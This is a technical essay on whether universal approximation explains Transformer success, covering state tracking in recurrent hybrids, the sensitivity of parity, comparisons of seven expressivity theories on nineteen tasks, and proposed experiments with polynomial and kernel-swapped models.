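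They found no clear difference in $A$ or in the irreducible loss $E$. The hybrid's estimated $E$ was lower in the free fit (1.60 against 1.65) but higher with fixed exponents (1.597 against 1.569).

This reversal makes the lower data coefficient less impressive. At 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, the fixed-exponent formulas give both architectures a loss of about 2.21, because the hybrid's higher $E$ cancels its advantage in $B$. The real models reached 2.14 and 2.17. The free fit predicts these values well, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The fit implies that a 7-billion-parameter Transformer needs 1.68 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 3.47. The hybrid's advantage at the tested sizes is real, but the fits don't establish which part of the loss it comes from.

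### Why expressivity might lower the loss

Very little text requires a model to track shuffled objects, so it isn't obvious why this ability would improve its MMLU score. Merrill and colleagues propose an explanation based on the quantization model of Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023), which treats language modelling as many separate tasks, each either learned or not.

The argument assumes that each token requires one task, and that the $k$-th most common task has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(s+1)}$ for some positive number $s$. A model learns a task once it has seen $T$ tokens that require it. If $T$ is 1,000 and a task comes up once in a million tokens, the model needs a billion tokens of text to learn it. With $D$ tokens, it learns roughly the $(D/T)^{1/(s+1)}$ most common tasks. The remaining tasks make up a share of the text proportional to $(D/T)^{-s/(s+1)}$. Many sudden improvements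 on individual tasks add up to a loss that falls smoothly as a power of $D$.

Merrill and colleagues then suppose that an architecture can't express a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tasks. A model can still approximate such a task by memorizing common cases, as in a lookup table, but this may take more examples ($T'$ instead of $T$) and more parameters. It may also reduce the loss by a smaller amount ($\Delta'$ instead of $\Delta$). If $L_0$ is the loss on an unlearned task and $\gamma = s/(s+1)$, the loss becomes

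$$L(D) = L_\infty + c\,\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\,T^{\gamma} + \varepsilon\,\Delta'\,T'^{\gamma}\bigr]\,D^{-\gamma},\qquad L_\infty = L_0 - (1-\varepsilon)\Delta - \varepsilon\Delta',$$

where $c$ depends only on $s$. A more expressive architecture has a smaller $\varepsilon$ and therefore a lower loss at every $D$, but the same exponent. If memorizing works just as well in the end ($\Delta' = \Delta$), the irreducible loss doesn't change either, and only the data coefficient improves. Parameters that a model no longer spends on memorizing are also free for other tasks, which is how more expressive power could improve answers to questions that have nothing to do with state tracking.

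In the fixed-exponent fit, the Transformer's data coefficient is about 13% higher than the hybrid's. With $\gamma = 0.22$, the theory would predict that gap if the hybrid could express every task, while the Transformer couldn't express a fifth of them and needed ten times as many examples for each of those. If it needed 1,000 times as many examples, fewer than 4% of tasks would be enough to produce the same gap. Nobody has measured what share of tasks the Transformer can't express or how many more examples it needs for them, so a wide range of results is compatible with the theory.

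The theory also has two more specific problems. First, memorizing should take extra parameters as well as extra data, but Merrill and colleagues found no clear difference in the parameter coefficient. They conclude that their results fit best if inexpressible tasks require only more data, which is hard to reconcile with the use of a lookup table. Second, the theory counts a task as inexpressible if no single model can solve it at every length, but the examples in real text have limited length. A Transformer with enough layers can track a few dozen swaps exactly without a table. Merrill and colleagues present the theory as a plausible hypothesis and caution against relying on its exact numbers.

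### Removing the negative eigenvalues

Changing $2\beta_t$ back to $\beta_t$ removes the hybrid's negative eigenvalues, and with them its ability to track five objects in the long synthetic tests. The parameter count and the amount of computation stay almost the same, so the change is close to the kind of intervention in Woodward's account of explanation. If the hybrids do better because they can track states over any length, removing the negative eigenvalues should make them worse.

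Merrill and colleagues tried this on the synthetic tasks and on language models with up to 1 billion parameters. They measured the language models' loss, in bits per byte, on texts from mathematics, code and question-answering benchmarks. They didn't test Mamba2, a newer version of Mamba, on the synthetic tasks.

| Architecture | State tracking, 128 updates (fraction correct) | Language, 1 billion parameters (bits per byte, lower is better) |
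|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.23 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid, negative eigenvalues | 1.00 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 0.36 | 0.667 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | 1.00 | 0.677 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | 0.22 | 0.674 |
| Hybrid with Mamba2 | Not tested | 0.698 |

The hybrid's state tracking collapsed, but its language score didn't get worse. The hybrid with negative eigenvalues had a better language score than the one without them at four of the seven model sizes and a worse one at three. Among the pure recurrent models, the version without negative eigenvalues scored better at six of the seven sizes. At 1 billion parameters, that version also scored better than the Transformer, although it could neither track five objects through 128 updates nor reliably look up a bit in a list of 128.

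Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this result may conflict with their theory. They suggest that Gated DeltaNet might have some other advantage over attention, or might be more expressive than a Transformer even without negative eigenvalues.

Merrill and colleagues also point to Mamba2 as evidence that expressivity helps. It is limited to TC0, and hybrids containing it did worse than hybrids with Gated DeltaNet at all seven sizes. But Mamba2 differs from Gated DeltaNet in other ways too, such as having no operation that erases what is stored under one key while leaving the rest in place. They also combined Mamba2 with feed-forward layers, which isn't standard, though it did worse without them. And a hybrid can do better than a Transformer without solving anything outside TC0, since the Mamba2 hybrid, which is itself limited to TC0, had a lower loss at every size except the largest.

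The ablation counts against the idea that state tracking over unlimited lengths improves language models, but it leaves open whether shorter state tracking does. The hybrid without negative eigenvalues still tracked state perfectly for up to 32 updates and was 96% correct at 64, and ordinary text may never require more. The Transformer struggled with only four updates, so perhaps the recurrent layers help by making short sequences of updates easier to learn.

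### Later evidence

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) supports the reply that Gated DeltaNet is more expressive even without negative eigenvalues. It sorts state tracking into four levels, each of which corresponds to something that programs do with variables:

| Level | Example in a program |
|---|---|
| Write once | Set a constant, `x = 4`, and never change it |
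| Overwrite | Set `x = 4`, then later `x = 2` |
| Update from the old value | `x = x + 5` |
| Swap | Exchange the values of `x` and `y` |

To overwrite a value, a model only has to erase what is stored under one key and write something new. Gated DeltaNet can do this without negative eigenvalues. The paper proves that such a network can solve every problem at the overwrite level and some at the level above. In tests with up to 64,000 updates, recurrent models without negative eigenvalues succeeded even on tasks that compute a variable's new value from its old one. Transformers trained on the same data didn't generalize to longer inputs even at the easiest level.

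Overwriting is probably much more common in text than long sequences of swaps, which could explain why removing the negative eigenvalues made no difference. If Transformers use low precision, there are overwriting problems they can't solve, so the recurrent network has an advantage in expressivity. But the same paper proves that Transformers with idealized attention can solve every problem in the first three levels if their precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. In that case the recurrent network's advantage would again have to lie in learning.

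*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also tested commercial models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families. The models did well on the two easier levels. On the harder levels they got worse as the sequences grew longer, and they were almost never right on the hardest problems. Evidently a language model can be very useful without reliable state tracking of this kind.

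*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replicating the ablation. It extends Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet in which different parts of the state can decay at different rates. Allowing negative values in two places lets the network perform rotations as well as reflections, so a single layer can track any shuffle of four objects. On synthetic tasks with three and four objects, this version generalized best to longer sequences. But in language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, it performed about as well as ordinary Kimi Delta Attention, and both did better than Transformers.

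The results of Siems and colleagues and of Merrill and colleagues agree that replacing attention with recurrent layers improves language models at these sizes, but giving the recurrent layers more power to track states does not. One possible reason comes from *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), which found that in hybrid language models, the recurrent layers build the queries that standard attention uses to look up information in the text. A hybrid might therefore do better because its queries are better, and better queries don't require solving any problem outside TC0.

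## Functions a Transformer can represent but does not learn

Universality can explain the success of Transformers only if training finds weights that give a good approximation. The best-studied case where training often fails to do this is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A person can do it by reading the string once and remembering whether the count so far is odd or even. Transformers can represent the solution in several ways, but training often doesn't find any of them, in some experiments even for strings of eight bits.

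### How a Transformer can compute parity

A single Transformer layer can compute parity for strings of one fixed length. The last token attends equally to all $n$ tokens, so it receives the average of the bits, $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of ones. A feed-forward layer with $n$ ReLU units can then compute a zigzag function of this average that equals 0 when $k$ is even and 1 when $k$ is odd. For example, if three of eight bits are ones, the average is 0.375, where the zigzag equals 1.

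This construction needs more units for longer strings. A single Transformer that works at every length is harder to build, but David Chiang and Peter Cholak found one with two layers in 2022. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga point out that the positional encodings in that Transformer depend on the length of the whole string, and that later constructions made other impractical assumptions, such as heads that attend to only one token. Their four-layer construction avoids these assumptions. It uses softmax attention, needs no layer normalization, and works whether or not tokens can attend to later ones. Parity is in TC0, so the limits on state tracking don't rule it out.

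### Sensitivity

What makes parity unusual is that every bit always matters. The sensitivity of a function $f$ on a string $x$ is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped singly. Its average over all strings of length $n$ is

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{\,i : f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\},$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. The table works this out on three bits for parity and for majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of the bits are ones.

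| Strings | Bits that change parity | Bits that change majority |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 0 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 3 | 2 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 |
| Average over all eight | 3 | 1.5 |

In 001, for example, flipping either zero creates a majority of ones, but flipping the one doesn't change the majority. Majority's average sensitivity grows only like $\sqrt n$, so the gap between it and parity widens with length. For 101 bits, the average sensitivity is about 8 for majority and 101 for parity.

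Kozachinskiy and colleagues use this difference to prove that one layer can't compute parity if the same weights must work at every length. In a single layer, each bit adds one of two fixed amounts to the numerator and denominator of the softmax average, depending on its value. Each head's output is therefore a ratio of linear functions of the bits, and the rest of the model reduces to a fixed set of polynomial inequalities. An earlier theorem limits the average sensitivity of such inequalities to $\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$. Parity's average sensitivity is $n$, so computing it takes at least two layers.

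### Why sensitive solutions are fragile

The zigzag construction shows why parity might be hard to learn. With 1,000 bits, changing one bit changes the average by only 0.001. If a slightly wrong weight makes the average 0.2% too large, a string with 500 ones looks like one with 501, and the model gives the wrong answer. Most random strings have close to 500 ones, so nearly all the answers are wrong. A majority network with the same error would be wrong only for strings with exactly 500 ones, or about 2.5% of random strings.

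*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that every Transformer that computes a highly sensitive function is fragile in this way. Attention takes averages, so changing one bit among $n$ usually changes the result by about $1/n$. If changing any one bit can reverse the output, the model must amplify these small differences. It can use very large weights or layer normalization, which divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries and so magnifies small differences when the entries are almost equal. For parity, the amplification must increase with the length of the string.

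To measure fragility, Hahn and Rofin take a Transformer $T_\theta$ whose outputs are 1 and −1, and add a random vector $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ to its weights $\theta$. The average squared change in the output,

$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\bigl(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\bigr)^2,$$

is the sharpness of the solution. Their main theorem is that

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty} L_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(T_\theta)}{n} - \eta,$$

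where $\eta$ is tiny if the model's vectors have many more entries than the model has layers. For parity the right side is almost 1. A model that always output 0 would also have a squared error of 1, so even a minute change to the weights makes the model about as bad, on long enough strings, as one that ignores its input. For majority, $\mathrm{as}_n/n$ tends to zero, so the theorem doesn't imply any such fragility.

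Any parameter setting that solves parity is therefore isolated, and the loss rises steeply around it. Gradient-based training moves in steps of finite size and tends to settle in flatter regions, so it is likely to miss such a solution. But the theorem describes the loss landscape rather than the path that training takes through it. It also applies only in the limit of very long strings, and only to Transformers in which every token can attend to every other, which excludes GPT-style models.

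Hahn and Rofin's experiments fit the theory at short lengths. They trained Transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured the sharpness of the successful runs. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased for majority and two other low-sensitivity functions. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss dropped to zero just as the sharpness rose steeply.

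In another experiment, they trained models on some of the inputs to a random function of ten bits and had the models fill in the outputs for the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals. New models that learned the completed functions from all their inputs and outputs had lower sharpness than models that learned the originals. This suggests that the preference for low sensitivity comes from the shape of the loss landscape. The preference is a clear example of inductive bias, which universality theorems do not cover.

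Intermediate tokens remove the problem for parity. If the model writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends on only two bits. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness then stayed low even for about 300 bits. But *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if each head attends to a single token, the number of intermediate tokens must grow in proportion to the length of the string. The models trained in that paper, which used ordinary attention, succeeded on up to 500 bits if they wrote down at least roughly every third running parity.

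### Starting from random weights

Training starts from random weights, so it also matters how much of the space of possible weights a function occupies. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) consider a function's whole sensitivity profile, which records how many strings have each sensitivity, rather than only the average. On three-bit strings, majority has sensitivity 0 on two strings and 2 on the other six, while parity has sensitivity 3 on all eight.

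Kövér and colleagues prove that, with probability one, a Transformer with random weights has many strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently long length. A string has sensitivity 0 if changing any single bit leaves the output the same. For a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, the guaranteed number of these strings at length $n$ is about $n^{59}$. Parity has none, so the set of weights that compute it at all lengths has zero volume. Majority has exponentially many, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that its weights occupy a positive volume. Only about 63% of Boolean functions have even one string of sensitivity 0, so the result isn't explained just by insensitive functions being more common.

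However, the theorem also covers outputting the first bit, which Kövér and colleagues easily trained Transformers to do at moderate lengths. Every string has sensitivity 1 under this function, so the weights that compute it have zero volume too. The researchers note that their impossibility results may apply only at lengths beyond practical use. Zero volume in the limit is therefore not enough to predict which functions Transformers will fail to learn. Their measurements at practical lengths are more informative. Randomly initialized Transformers had profiles heavily skewed towards zero, the skew persisted after training, and models trained on parity never reached the right profile.

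The volume of good solutions can also be turned into a bound on the number of examples a model needs. Imagine a learner that draws random weights again and again until a set of weights fits all the training examples. If a single draw computes the target function with probability $p$, the learner's error is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ once the number of examples exceeds

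$$\frac{-\ln p + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $p = 2^{-1000}$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, about 14,000 examples are enough, so the formula shows that a function can be rare among random weights and still need few examples. The learner is only a stand-in for real training, since it would need roughly $2^{1000}$ draws.

*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) applies this to functions with short programs in C-RASP. C-RASP is a small programming language. At each position in the input, a program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare these counts. Any C-RASP program can be translated into a GPT-style Transformer with softmax attention, so a single Transformer can compute the program's function at every input length.

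For example, a program can check whether brackets balance by counting them and confirming that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that a Transformer with $L$ layers and vectors of size $d$ can learn this from on the order of $Ld/\varepsilon$ examples, whereas counting all the weights gives a bound of $Ld^2/\varepsilon$. The theory-to-practice gap does not apply to their result because the bound covers only functions with short programs, not every function that networks approximate well. They call the bound preliminary and didn't test it on trained models.

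Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, reach similar conclusions from sharpness. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, each taken over some subset of the bits. Their upper bound on the error for new data gets worse as these subsets become larger or more numerous. For the parity of a whole string, the bound grows exponentially with length if the model answers at once, but only linearly if it writes intermediate steps. An upper bound's growth doesn't prove that learning must fail. The bound also assumes that training finds weights at least as small and as flat as those they constructed, a condition the trained weights easily met in their experiments.

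### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Each of these results concerns only a few functions. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) used 19 tasks to compare seven theories of what Transformers can do. They derived a prediction of "easy" or "hard" from each theory for every task it applied to, and proved new theorems where the literature had no answer.

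They then ran three sets of experiments. In the first, they trained four-layer Transformers from scratch on up to 65,536 examples and tested them on new inputs of the same length, from 8 to 256. The second tested length generalization, which means succeeding on inputs longer than any in training. The models trained on lengths up to 32 and were tested on lengths up to 256. In the third, they gave the tasks to pretrained language models. A task counted as easy if at least one model scored 90% at the greatest length, on a scale where guessing scores 0%, so a yes-or-no task required 95% correct answers.

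The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. The last row is a baseline calculated from the same outcomes.

| Theory | What it counts as easy | Same length (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Pretrained (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Patterns that heads can recognize if each picks out one earlier token | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Problems for circuits of constant depth without majority gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
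| TC0 | The same with majority gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Problems that a program can solve by counting | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Problems that many small computers can solve in a fixed number of rounds of messages | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Problems that need only a short summary of the earlier text and a few tokens from it | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Functions whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than length | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
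| None | Nothing: call every task hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were right in the same-length experiment, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. TC0 is the clearest example. It predicts that 17 tasks are easy, but the models learned only eight of them. It predicts that two tasks are hard, both of which ask whether a path connects two points in a graph, and both were.

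This is what one would expect if training is the main limitation. A prediction that a task is easy usually means that someone has constructed suitable weights by hand. For TC0, it means only that no theorem rules such weights out. Universality guarantees that suitable weights exist for an even broader range of tasks. For inputs of any one length, it implies that some Transformer can do each of the 19 tasks. As a prediction of what these models would learn, that would have been right for only eight of them.

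Some of C-RASP's success comes from rating 12 tasks as hard when most of the tasks were hard. For pretrained models, a baseline that rates every task as hard beats all seven theories. But six of the seven tasks that C-RASP rates as easy were easy in the same-length experiment, a better record than any other theory's. If a task has a short counting program, that seems to be a useful sign that small Transformers can learn it.

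The outcomes for some of the tasks show where the theories went wrong:

| Task | Same length | Longer inputs | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits ones? | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Majority | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Parity | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Parity of a few hidden positions | Easy | Easy | Not tested |
| Find the last occurrence of a symbol and return what followed it | Easy | Easy | Hard |
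| Do the same twice in a row | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Balanced brackets of one type, any depth | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Binary addition | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Is a given edge in a list of edges? | Hard | Hard | Easy |

Star-free, AC0 and BAPO classify majority as hard because they assume that a head attends to single tokens and can't take an average. But Transformers learned majority and generalized from 32 bits to 256. C-RASP has the opposite limitation. Its counts work like attention that weights every token equally, so it classifies finding the last occurrence of a symbol as hard, but Transformers learned that task too. Altabaa and colleagues prove that this limitation can make C-RASP programs very large. For one family of lookup tasks with keys of $m$ bits, a C-RASP program needs a size on the order of $2^m/m$, while one softmax head needs a width on the order of $m$. For 20-bit keys,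 that is about 52,000 against 20, up to constant factors.

Four theories correctly predict that parity is hard, but three of them do so because their simplified models can't express it, whereas real Transformers can. The training results point to a problem with learning instead. Given 65,536 training examples of eight bits each, the models classified only 49.7% to 59.1% of those same examples correctly. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so each appeared about 256 times on average, and a lookup table with 256 entries would have scored 100%. The zigzag construction needs eight hidden units at this length, and each layer of these models had 1,024, though they used a smooth variant of ReLU.

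Altabaa and colleagues suspect that, of the seven theories, sensitivity comes closest to the real reason. It can't be the whole reason at eight bits, since Hahn and Rofin's theorem is about very long strings and they had dozens of successful runs with 25 bits. The training setup must have contributed. Every run took 2,048 steps, and other settings might have worked better. Subramaniam and colleagues' guided Transformer also improved on parity when only its training changed. This evidence makes a failure of training more likely than a limit of the architecture, but it doesn't show how much of the failure a better training method could remove.

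Experiments on finding an edge in a list give similar evidence. The models failed when the only training signal was whether the final answer was right. When training also labeled each edge by whether it matched the query, they succeeded at every length except 128, where they narrowly missed the threshold. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the original failure was one of learning. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because they also moved the query to the front of the list, where the model could compare each edge with it while processing the list. Still, the results show that a small Transformer can represent the search.

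Some of the successes were also fragile. For the parity of a few hidden positions, at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each length from 64 upwards, and one success was enough for a grade of "easy". Altabaa and colleagues tested three model sizes with nine positional encodings on longer inputs, and no encoding worked for every task. Only relative encodings worked for finding the last occurrence of a symbol. Balanced brackets of any depth worked only without positional encoding, and then in only one of five runs. These choices hardly matter for universality, but they determined which tasks the models learned in a way that generalized to longer inputs.

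### What pretrained models do

The five pretrained models were GPT-4o mini (July 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described the task and gave three solved examples. Altabaa and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning because the seven theories concern answers produced without intermediate steps.

Under these conditions, the models reliably handled only two kinds of task at length 128: checking whether all bits are ones and finding an edge in a list. The small Transformers couldn't find edges, but they had learned majority and how to report the symbol in a given position, and the models failed at both. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine which tasks are easy. Pretraining on broad data enables models to compute some functions but not others, and how a model divides text into tokens may also matter.

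When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason, it solved most of the tasks up to length 128, including parity. The main exceptions were binary addition and some of the bracket tasks, and the bracket failures were probably due mostly to the unusual answer format. So when a model can't compute a function in one pass, it can often do so by writing out the steps, as the work on sensitivity predicts.

### Are these tasks too artificial?

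A defender of the argument from universality can reply that nobody uses a language model to count ones in random strings, and that perhaps almost all the functions that matter for natural data are both representable and learnable. Hahn and Rofin similarly suggest that Transformers should generalize well to the extent that real-world data has bounded sensitivity. This is plausible for much of language, since changing one word in a long film review seldom turns it from positive to negative. Average sensitivity also weights every string equally, though most random strings of words are not text that anyone would write.

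A bias toward simple functions may even help on such data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) trains Transformers and plain multilayer networks on noisy versions of the parity of a few hidden bits. It finds that the Transformer's strong simplicity bias helps it learn from noisy data, but makes it miss some complex features when the data also contain an easier shortcut. Web text is full of noise and shortcuts, so both effects could matter for models trained on it.

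But the reply doesn't cover everything people want from these models. Amiri and colleagues show that the sensitivity of multiplication and of finding a median also grows in proportion to the length of the input. Both are ordinary tasks in TC0 that are hard for Transformers that answer without intermediate steps. Hahn and Rofin warn that a bias towards low sensitivity may not always help in practice. The reply is still a reasonable guess about language as a whole, but it needs to be checked with measurements of real tasks.

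If natural data require only functions of low sensitivity, training would find good weights for them because the Transformer's inductive bias suits the data. Universality doesn't contribute to that match. Flipping one input bit changes the output of a random Boolean function about half of the time, so its average sensitivity is about $n/2$. Nearly all the functions of long strings that a universality theorem covers are therefore about half as sensitive as parity. If natural tasks never require such functions, then by Strevens's test the ability to represent them makes no difference to the Transformer's success.

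The history of the field supports the same conclusion. Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks learn parity easily and extend it correctly to longer strings. Transformers still replaced them as language models.

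## Experiments that could test the link

To test the link, researchers have to train models of several sizes from both a universal family and a non-universal one, and compare how loss falls as the models grow. They can't compare a single universal Transformer with a non-universal one, because every trained Transformer is finite and therefore not universal.

Even then, universality predicts very little. A non-universal family may level off at a higher loss, but only if the task requires functions it can't approximate. Universality doesn't predict which family will have the lower loss at any particular size.

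A low floor is also hard to detect. Suppose a family's avoidable loss starts at 1.00, 0.01 of it remains at any size, and the rest falls as a power law in size with an exponent of 0.34. Over a thousandfold increase in size, the loss stays within 0.01 of a curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.327. A non-universal family can therefore look like a universal one that improves slightly more slowly.

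Five kinds of experiment could test the link better. Some would make the error floor high enough to measure, and others would test the rival explanations: approximation rate, inductive bias and ease of training.

### Polynomial twins

The most direct test would compare two nearly identical families of models, only one of which is universal. One family could consist of Transformers with $L$ layers that only add and multiply. Their attention has no softmax, so each head outputs $\sum_j (q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j$. Their feed-forward layers use the activation $\sigma(x) = x^2$, and they have no layer normalization. Queries, keys and values are linear in the layer's input, so their product has degree 3, and squaring doubles the degree. One layer therefore computes a polynomial of degree at most 6, and $L$ layers compute one of degree at most $6^L$, however wide they are.

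This limit makes the family non-universal. Suppose a function of one number alternates between 1 and −1 at eight points. A polynomial with an error below 1 at all eight would have the right sign at each, so it would cross zero at least seven times. A polynomial of degree 6 can't do that, so no one-layer network of this kind has a smaller maximum error than a network that always outputs zero. With two layers, the degree limit is 36, and the same argument applies with 38 alternating points.

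The number of layers has to stay fixed, because polynomial activation functions give a universal family if the depth can grow. *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (Kidger and Lyons, 2019) proved this. Two squares are enough to multiply two numbers, since $xy = \tfrac14\bigl[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\bigr]$, so a deep enough network can build up any polynomial.

Replacing $x^2$ with $\max(0,x)^2$, which is not a polynomial, is enough to make the universal twin, because the classical theorem then applies to the feed-forward layers. With two or more layers and positional encoding, attention only has to add up recoded tokens, much as in the proofs for plain averaging. The twins can have the same depth, number of parameters, data and training budget, and only their width would vary. A universal twin with twice as many hidden units can copy the polynomial one exactly, because $x^2 = \max(0,x)^2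 + \max(0,-x)^2$.

If language requires functions outside the polynomial family, that family's loss should level off above the matched family's as both get wider. If only the approximation rate or ease of training matters, the loss curves may have different heights or slopes, but neither should level off at a higher loss than the other. The alternating function would serve as a check, because the polynomial family must fail to approximate it.

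This test limits how deep the networks can be. Any function of $n$ tokens from a finite vocabulary is a polynomial of degree at most $n$, if each token is encoded as a one-hot vector (all zeros except for a single 1). Four layers allow a degree of 1,296, so the degree limit doesn't rule out any function of 1,024 tokens. For passages of that length, the twins can have at most three layers, and networks that shallow are poor language models.

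Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) give a small example of an error floor that depends on the data in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*. They trained networks with a single bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear functions of its input, to identify which of four numbers is the second-largest. Without constant terms, such a network gives the same answer for $x$ and $-x$. But the second-largest number in $-x$ is in the same position as the third-largest in $x$, so the network can be right about at most one of the two. Accuracy levelled off near 50% on Gaussian inputs, which are symmetric about zero, but the same architecture scored above 90% on three kinds of input without that symmetry.

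They also trained an almost purely polynomial language model with two attention layers and 2.9 million parameters, but they did not train an otherwise identical model with softmax. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) describes another nearly suitable architecture, which alternates linear attention with bilinear layers, but the paper is about learning from examples in the prompt.

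Logan Riggs made the closest comparison at a larger scale in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026). Riggs trained four language models with about 500 million parameters on web text, with either standard or bilinear versions of attention and the feed-forward layers. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss. It also had about 10% more parameters, but the training settings had been tuned for softmax. The bilinear models did much worse at a smaller size.

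More importantly, Riggs's bilinear models weren't polynomial, because they kept normalization. Normalizing the vector $(x, 1)$ by its root mean square turns $x$ into $\sqrt2\,x/\sqrt{x^2+1}$, an S-shaped function like those in the 1989 universal approximation theorems. Even without normalization, 18 such layers would allow polynomials of degree $10^{18}$. The result shows that softmax isn't essential for a low loss, but it doesn't show how a non-universal family behaves.

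In *PowerSoftmax*, Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024) built a polynomial language model with 1.4 billion parameters to run on encrypted data, where only additions and multiplications are possible. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 60.7% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 61.0% for the original model. But they trained it with division and layer normalization, and replaced these with polynomials afterwards. Polynomials of unlimited degree can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, so this success was possible in principle whether or not language needs a universal family.

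The main confound is training stability. If the input to a two-layer polynomial network grows by 10%, the output can grow by a factor of $1.1^{36}$, or about 31. With three layers, the factor is about 870 million. The universal twin has the same problem, so the comparison may still be fair. But both twins could be too hard to train for the result to be informative.

One remedy would be to train both with normalization and then remove it gradually. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues did this with GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced one normalization at a time with division by a fixed number and kept training between replacements. The largest model's loss on a filtered text collection rose from 2.374 to 2.399. Removing all the normalization at once ruined the models. These models still had softmax, so gradual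 removal might not work for polynomial twins.

A variation on the twins would separate the effect of universality from that of expressive power in general. Let the activation function be $x^2$ for positive inputs and $a\,x^2$ for negative ones. The family is polynomial if $a = 1$ and universal for every other value. But moving $a$ from 0.999 to 1 hardly changes what a network of practical size computes. If the loss also changes smoothly, it can't depend on universality itself, which disappears abruptly at $a = 1$.

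### A fairer kernel swap

When Wright and Gonzalez swapped the kernel, they also changed the number of features, the range of the attention scores and how well the training settings suited the model. A fairer experiment would change the kernel while matching the other three as closely as possible.

A kernel's number of features depends on the head dimension. A quadratic kernel has 2,145 features when the head dimension is 64. The power series of the exponential, cut off after degree 4, has 2,380 features when the head dimension is only 13. Heads built this way would have almost the same limit on rank but different kernels, and extra heads could make up for the smaller head's missing parameters. If rank explains the results, the two kinds of head should perform about equally well, and a quadratic kernel should catch up with the exponential one as its head dimension grows.

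We can separate the effects of universality and focus by testing a head that can focus but isn't universal, such as one with the standard exponential kernel and only two entries per query. This head can pick out any one of many keys arranged in a circle, but its table of scores has rank at most 2, so it can't approximate most patterns. If focus is what matters, the head should do well on tasks that require finding one token. If universality matters, it should do worse than quadratic heads whose dimension can grow. The circular arrangement may be hard to learn, so the experiment should include a simple lookup task to check whether the head learns to focus.

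Matching the scale of the scores also takes care. Doubling the scores 1 and 2 changes their softmax shares from 0.27 and 0.73 to 0.12 and 0.88, but if the kernel squares the scores, the shares stay at 0.2 and 0.8. A softmax head can therefore sharpen its focus by making its queries longer, but a purely quadratic head can't. Raising the power also sharpens the focus. The fourth power gives shares of 0.06 and 0.94, and Zimerman and colleagues found that attention became more localized as they raised the power.

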